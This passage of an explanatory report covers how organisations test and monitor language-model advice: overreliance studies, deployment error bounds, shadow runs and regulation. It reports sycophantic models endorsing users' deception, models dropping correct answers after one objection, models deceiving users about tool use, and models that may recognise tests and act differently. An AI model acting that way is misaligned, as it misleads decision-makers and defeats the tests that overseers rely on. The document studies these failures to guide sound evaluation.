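Another task required consultants to recommend a strategy for a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without it. The researchers chose the task because it was difficult for GPT-4, so the figure does not estimate how often consultants are misled in ordinary work. It does show that a model can help professionals on one task and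 lead them to a wrong answer on another that looks similar. Newer models may well solve this task, but any model will have some limit of this kind.

People can also fail to get good advice out of a capable model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than a control group that used its usual methods, such as a search engine.

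Users often left out important symptoms, and sometimes a model suggested the right condition but the user did not adopt it. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a director who describes the proposed purchase in three sentences is using a model in the same way. Giving the model the complete file tests how well it uses the facts, but finding out whether users would supply those facts requires a test with real users.

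### Flattery, framing and possible remedies

Executives often consult a model when they already have a preference. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. In the experiments, flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right, yet they rated those answers as better and trusted them more. The experiments dealt with personal conflicts rather than business, so the size of the effect on executive decisions is unknown. Still, these ratings are a reason not to judge a model by how satisfied executives are with its advice.

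The panel maker can test this by giving the model two versions of an old file that differ only in whether the covering note says the chief executive favours or opposes the purchase. The chief executive's view could contain real information, so both notes should state that it is a first impression and that all the evidence is in the file. If the recommendation still follows the chief executive's opinion, the model is repeating that opinion instead of giving the directors an independent one. A similar pair can describe the same forecast as a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure.

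To reduce overreliance, people can write down their own answer before they see the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that force people to think before accepting advice. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. The task concerned food choices, and the AI was simulated.

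The Nvidia experiment suggests that this remedy isn't enough by itself, because everyone recorded a private forecast first and the ChatGPT group still moved towards a worse one. But writing down the person's first answer also lets a firm compare it with the model's answer and the final decision, and so estimate u and c for decisions whose outcomes it later learns.

The design of the tool may also matter. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Camuffo and colleagues in which a guided assistant and a general chatbot had different effects on whether users evaluated advice critically or handed over the decision. They also cite work by Kanis and colleagues in which using a model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly under time pressure. A board whose papers list more risks will therefore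 not necessarily forecast better.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining a model's answer with discussion among people. That is sensible, but their experiment had no group that did both. Discussion may expose a model's mistake, or one confident colleague may persuade the others to accept it. A fair test would compare four groups on many forecasts: one using ChatGPT, one using discussion, one using both and one using neither.

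### What boards actually do

Some firms already buy model forecasts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic says it provides a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector. Another start-up, Preseen, says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. These are the sellers' own accounts, and neither company says whether its forecasts led any client to a better decision.

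Success stories are also a biased sample, because less successful traders seldom get news coverage. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, the sixth-best return in its history. Skill may have contributed, but the highest returns among a very large number of traders usually also involve a good deal of luck.

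Very little is known about how boards use language models. A director may ask one to summarise the papers, find weaknesses in a plan or recommend a vote, and each use carries different risks. Minutes rarely record such details, and companies have good reasons to keep them private. A survey that found better results among firms using models would not show that the models caused them, because well-run firms may adopt new tools sooner. Neither researchers nor companies can tell whether a model's advice improved decisions unless companies record that advice, including what they rejected, before they know the outcome.

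## Deciding whether to deploy, and testing again afterwards

Suppose the ministry's fourteen regions send in 3,000 files a year, each about whether a local insulation scheme is worth continuing. The ministry wants a model to draft the recommendation and an official to decide. Whether to go ahead depends on the model's test results, which files it will receive, how much error the ministry will accept and whether anyone would notice if the model got worse. The ministry can work through these questions in order and write down its answers.

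| Step | The ministry's version |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Draft a recommendation on one region's scheme from a complete file |
| Excluded cases | Missing figures, several schemes at once, languages nobody has tested |
| Limit on error | Serious errors in fewer than 1% of files |
| Test of the whole system | Officials use the ministry's own software on closed files |
| Shadow run | The model drafts on incoming files, but the officials deciding them don't see the drafts |
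| Staged release | One region, then four, then all fourteen |
| Grounds for stopping | Four serious errors in 100 reviewed files, or a change of model without notice |

### Permitted uses and limits on error

A model should be approved only for the kinds of question it has been tested on. A Russian news report, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), says that researchers from University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on climate science and policy. The models were right 72% to 89% of the time when asked whether a single measure, such as a ban on building nuclear power stations, would increase or reduce warming. They did no better than guessing when asked about the combined effect of two measures. A ministry that had tested a model only on single measures might reasonably approve it for those, but would have no grounds for using it to assess measures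 in combination.

The approval should also name the model version and the language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), all six models answered medical questions competently in English, but the smaller ones that poorer health services can afford were less dependable in another language. Many of their wrong answers were fluent and confident. The study covers only 128 responses and one pair of languages, and its reviewers at first disagreed about which answers were harmful. This is limited evidence for a general claim, but it is enough to justify testing in the language that staff will use.

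Excluding a kind of case helps only if someone can recognise it before the model answers. A form can catch a missing figure, but an unusual legal condition on page 30 may go unnoticed. The test should therefore include some files that the model is not supposed to receive, to see how many reach it.

The ministry needs to set its error limit before it sees any results, because a team that has spent months on a project and finds 2.4% serious errors can easily decide that 3% was always acceptable. It also has to define a serious error, for example as one that would change the recommendation and that an official would probably miss. The cost ratio can guide how low to set the limit.

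### How many cases rule out a rare failure

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The ministry therefore needs 300 cases without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to much rarer events. A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 of them.

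Every failure in the test raises the number of cases needed.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 |

A test of 300 cases that allows no failures will often reject a model that is good enough. If the model's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. The same model would have about a 79% chance of passing a test of 2,000 cases that allows up to 12 failures. At 3,000 files a year, a shadow run would supply 2,000 cases in eight months, but experts would have to review them all.

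The cases must also be independent. Asking about each of 60 files five times produces 300 answers but only 60 cases, so the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice four out of five, 300 apparently clean cases give a bound of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

None of this covers kinds of case that the test left out. Suppose the tested kinds make up nine tenths of the real files and fail 1% of the time, while the remaining tenth is of an untested kind that fails 30% of the time. Then

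overall failure rate = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

The untested cases alone add 3 points to the total, and the ministry would not discover this by adding thousands of routine files to its test. It can exclude cases of the untested kind or sample them separately. Even 30 such cases without a failure would help, since they would put the failure rate for that kind below 10% and its contribution to the total below 1 point.

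### Users, shadow running and staged release

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) argues for testing the running system, including its prompts, templates and human reviewers, instead of the model alone. The test also needs to include real users, because in the British experiment with medical scenarios, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone.

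Users can also talk a model out of a correct answer. The climate researchers asked 15 models to assess common misconceptions, then argued with the models' answers. After several rounds, accuracy had fallen by 30% to 35%. In most cases the model changed its answer after the first objection, which was only that the user didn't think the answer was right. Whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist or a sceptic made no difference by itself. A test with one question per conversation would not reveal this weakness, so some of the ministry's testers should object to correct drafts and check whether the model keeps its answer.

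In a shadow run, the model works on the real mix of incoming files, and a bad draft harms nobody. Suppose the model and the officials agree on 430 of 500 files and disagree on 70. Experts should examine all 70 without knowing which recommendation came from the model, because the officials will sometimes be wrong. They should also examine a random 100 of the 430, since the model and the officials can make the same mistake. If they find no shared error in those 100, up to 3% of the 430 files, or about 13, could still contain one.

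A shadow run can't show whether officials would catch a bad draft, because they never see the drafts. The ministry has to wait until the first stage of the release to find out. If that stage covers one region, which handles about 214 files a year, a 1% error rate would mean about two serious errors a year, compared with 30 across the whole country. But evidence would also build up more slowly. Even a full year in one region without a serious error would support an upper bound of only 1.4% on the serious error rate, so the first stage needs to last longer, or the ministry must also count the test and shadow results.

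Each stage also needs the same marking standard, which the Home Office's checks of its asylum summaries may have lacked.

A rule for stopping has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose the ministry reviews 100 files every month and stops the system if it finds four or more serious errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% in any month and about 20% over a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, there is a 74% chance that the ministry will stop the system after the first month's review. Some events should stop the system whatever the count, such as an invented legal rule that has already affected a decision. The ministry must also name someone with the authority to stop the system, and keep enough trained staff to do the work without it.

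### Do tests before release predict failures in use?

Few published studies appear to compare test results with later failures in use, and the most detailed comes from a developer studying its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model awaiting release write the next reply. They used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they made the same count in live conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

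They compared these replays with an older kind of test, which used difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The older tests did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI still considers the older tests better for risks that are very rare but severe, because a random sample of conversations would probably miss them.

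The replays were worse at predicting exact rates. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues committed to comparing the replays with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. The least accurate prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its search tool as a calculator. It did so 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, about 21 times as often as predicted.

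Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The harness mattered a great deal here, as it did with ARC-AGI-3, which is another reason to test in the software that staff will use.

The results may not apply to a ministry's work. The researchers left out conversations from business customers and any with attached files, which is how most government and business users would consult a model about a decision. They also counted only misbehaviour, so the results don't show how often the model gave bad advice. But a ministry that keeps its past requests can easily use the same method, by running them through a new model before switching to it and comparing the drafts.

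Organisations without such records can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of only about three. The errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Public conversations may therefore be adequate for checking a chatbot that answers short questions, but not an agent that works through files.

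### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentioned being tested in safety tests and in live use. The rates were similar except in tests where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes pointed out the attempt, which the developers think may be a good habit.

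They also warn that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates do not prove that it behaves the same way in both settings. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned being tested about as often in replayed conversations as in live ones, and far less often than in traditional tests. The ministry can reduce the problem by using real closed files with their ordinary clutter and removing labels such as "test case 14".

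### How users and their prompts change

A model can also become less suitable because different people start using it or its existing users start asking for different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. They sorted 479,000 English prompts from WildChat by period, by how early and how heavily people had used the service, and by place, with nine locations such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

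From these they built 192 comparisons, each between two copies of a small model. One copy was trained on prompts and answers from one group, such as users in Tokyo. The other, called the oracle, was trained on prompts and answers from the group that supplied the test prompts, such as users in California. Both copies answered 100 of the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The table shows how the first copy did against the oracle, averaged over three base models. Similarity between the two groups' prompts runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat score 0.96.

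| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons that the first copy lost, not a drop in accuracy. Two equally good models that never tied would each lose 50%. Over time, the oracle's lead was modest, at 44% to 37%, though it tended to grow as the training data aged.

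The results for types of user are harder to explain. Their prompts were the most similar of the three, yet the first copy lost almost every comparison that was not a tie. This may be partly because the oracle's training prompts and the test prompts came from the same people. Heavy users often reused the same template with small changes, so the oracle may have trained on near copies of the test prompts even though the researchers removed exact duplicates. Such contamination would exaggerate the effect of a change of users.

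Another limitation is that GPT-4o picked the reply it preferred without an answer key, so a model could lose because of its style while giving correct information. The trained models also had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a large commercial model trained on far more varied text may cope much better. LENS is good evidence that prompts differ between periods, users and places, but it can't predict how many more errors the ministry's model will make when a new region joins, so the ministry should check the new region's files.

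### A monitoring plan

For every file, the ministry should record what the model received, the model's version and settings, the sources it retrieved, its draft, its stated confidence, the official's decision and, where possible, the outcome. The sources can explain an error that is not visible in the draft. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, although the questions came from six regional news services, only one of which publishes in English. A regional office working in another language would want to know whether its advice relies on foreign summaries.

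Experts can't review every file, so they need a random sample to estimate the error rate and a targeted sample to find faults faster. The targeted sample concentrates on files where the official disagreed with the model, the model's confidence was low or the case was unusual. Combining the two samples without weighting them distorts the estimate. Suppose the system flags 100 of 1,000 files as doubtful, and experts review all 100 and find 10 errors. They also review a random 90 of the other 900 and find 2 errors. Each of those 2 represents ten files, so the estimate is 10 + 20 = 30 errors, or 3%. Dividing the 12 errors found by the 190 files reviewed would overstate the rate at 6.3%.

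The random sample should include drafts that look excellent. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model and has an interest in showing that outside checks are necessary, so the finding needs independent confirmation. It is still a good reason not to exempt polished drafts from review.

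When testers ask a model the same questions repeatedly, any change in the answers must come from the model, its software, its sources or chance. In 2026, for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and asylum support. The answers were often accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

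TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, gives examples from the five chatbots in the study. Several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days when asked when England last won a major football tournament, but answered 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. On 4 August, Gemini calculated how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total. The subtraction was correct, but the total included 1 August, so the answer was wrong.

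Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, but the design is useful because it repeats the questions on different days. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in seven, a test on a single day has an 86% chance of missing it. The ministry could ask 20 or 30 questions of its own each week, including some about recently changed rules, and update the answer key whenever the law changes.

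The ministry needs the random sample as well as the fixed questions, because fixed questions cannot show that the incoming files have changed. It should also decide in advance which events require a new test.

| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or search system | The fixed questions, and recent files replayed through the new system |
| New rule, price or tax | Questions whose answers have changed, with similar ones whose answers have not |
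| New region, language or group of users | A separate sample of their files, with every draft reviewed |
| More errors in the random sample | The full test, with the release back at an earlier stage |
| No known change for six months | The fixed questions and a larger random sample |

The last row matters because performance can change without any obvious cause. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The ministry's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available long enough to compare the two. Computer Weekly reports that Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute similarly warned governments against long contracts based on a model's temporary lead in price or benchmark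 scores.

### Legal duties and official advice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for accuracy and robustness in uses that it classifies as high-risk. These include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients and examining asylum claims. The requirements apply to these uses from December 2027. Using a model to advise a minister on closing a border, or a board on buying a rival, would generally not count as high-risk under the Act, no matter how much depends on the decision.

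Most of the Act's technical duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 9 requires testing against measures and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level, so each provider has to justify its own limits, which may need to be very different for a hospital and a benefits office.

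An organisation that uses a high-risk system has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A ministry that adapts a general chatbot to decide benefit claims may become the provider under Article 25 and take on the heavier duties.

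British policy relies more on advice. Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said at the event reported by Computer Weekly that British regulation is currently based on principles rather than detailed rules. The government's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises departments to keep meaningful human control of AI systems and to manage them throughout their life, including through testing and monitoring. The playbook is guidance, but departments that use a model must still comply with data protection and equality law.

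In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which directs federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies must stop using a system that does not meet these minimum practices unless they have a waiver. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies rather than a law, and it does not give the public new rights or bind private companies. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology also covers validity, reliability and monitoring, but it is voluntary. Neither these two documents nor the AI Act sets a general maximum error rate, so an agency or company that follows them still has to choose its own.
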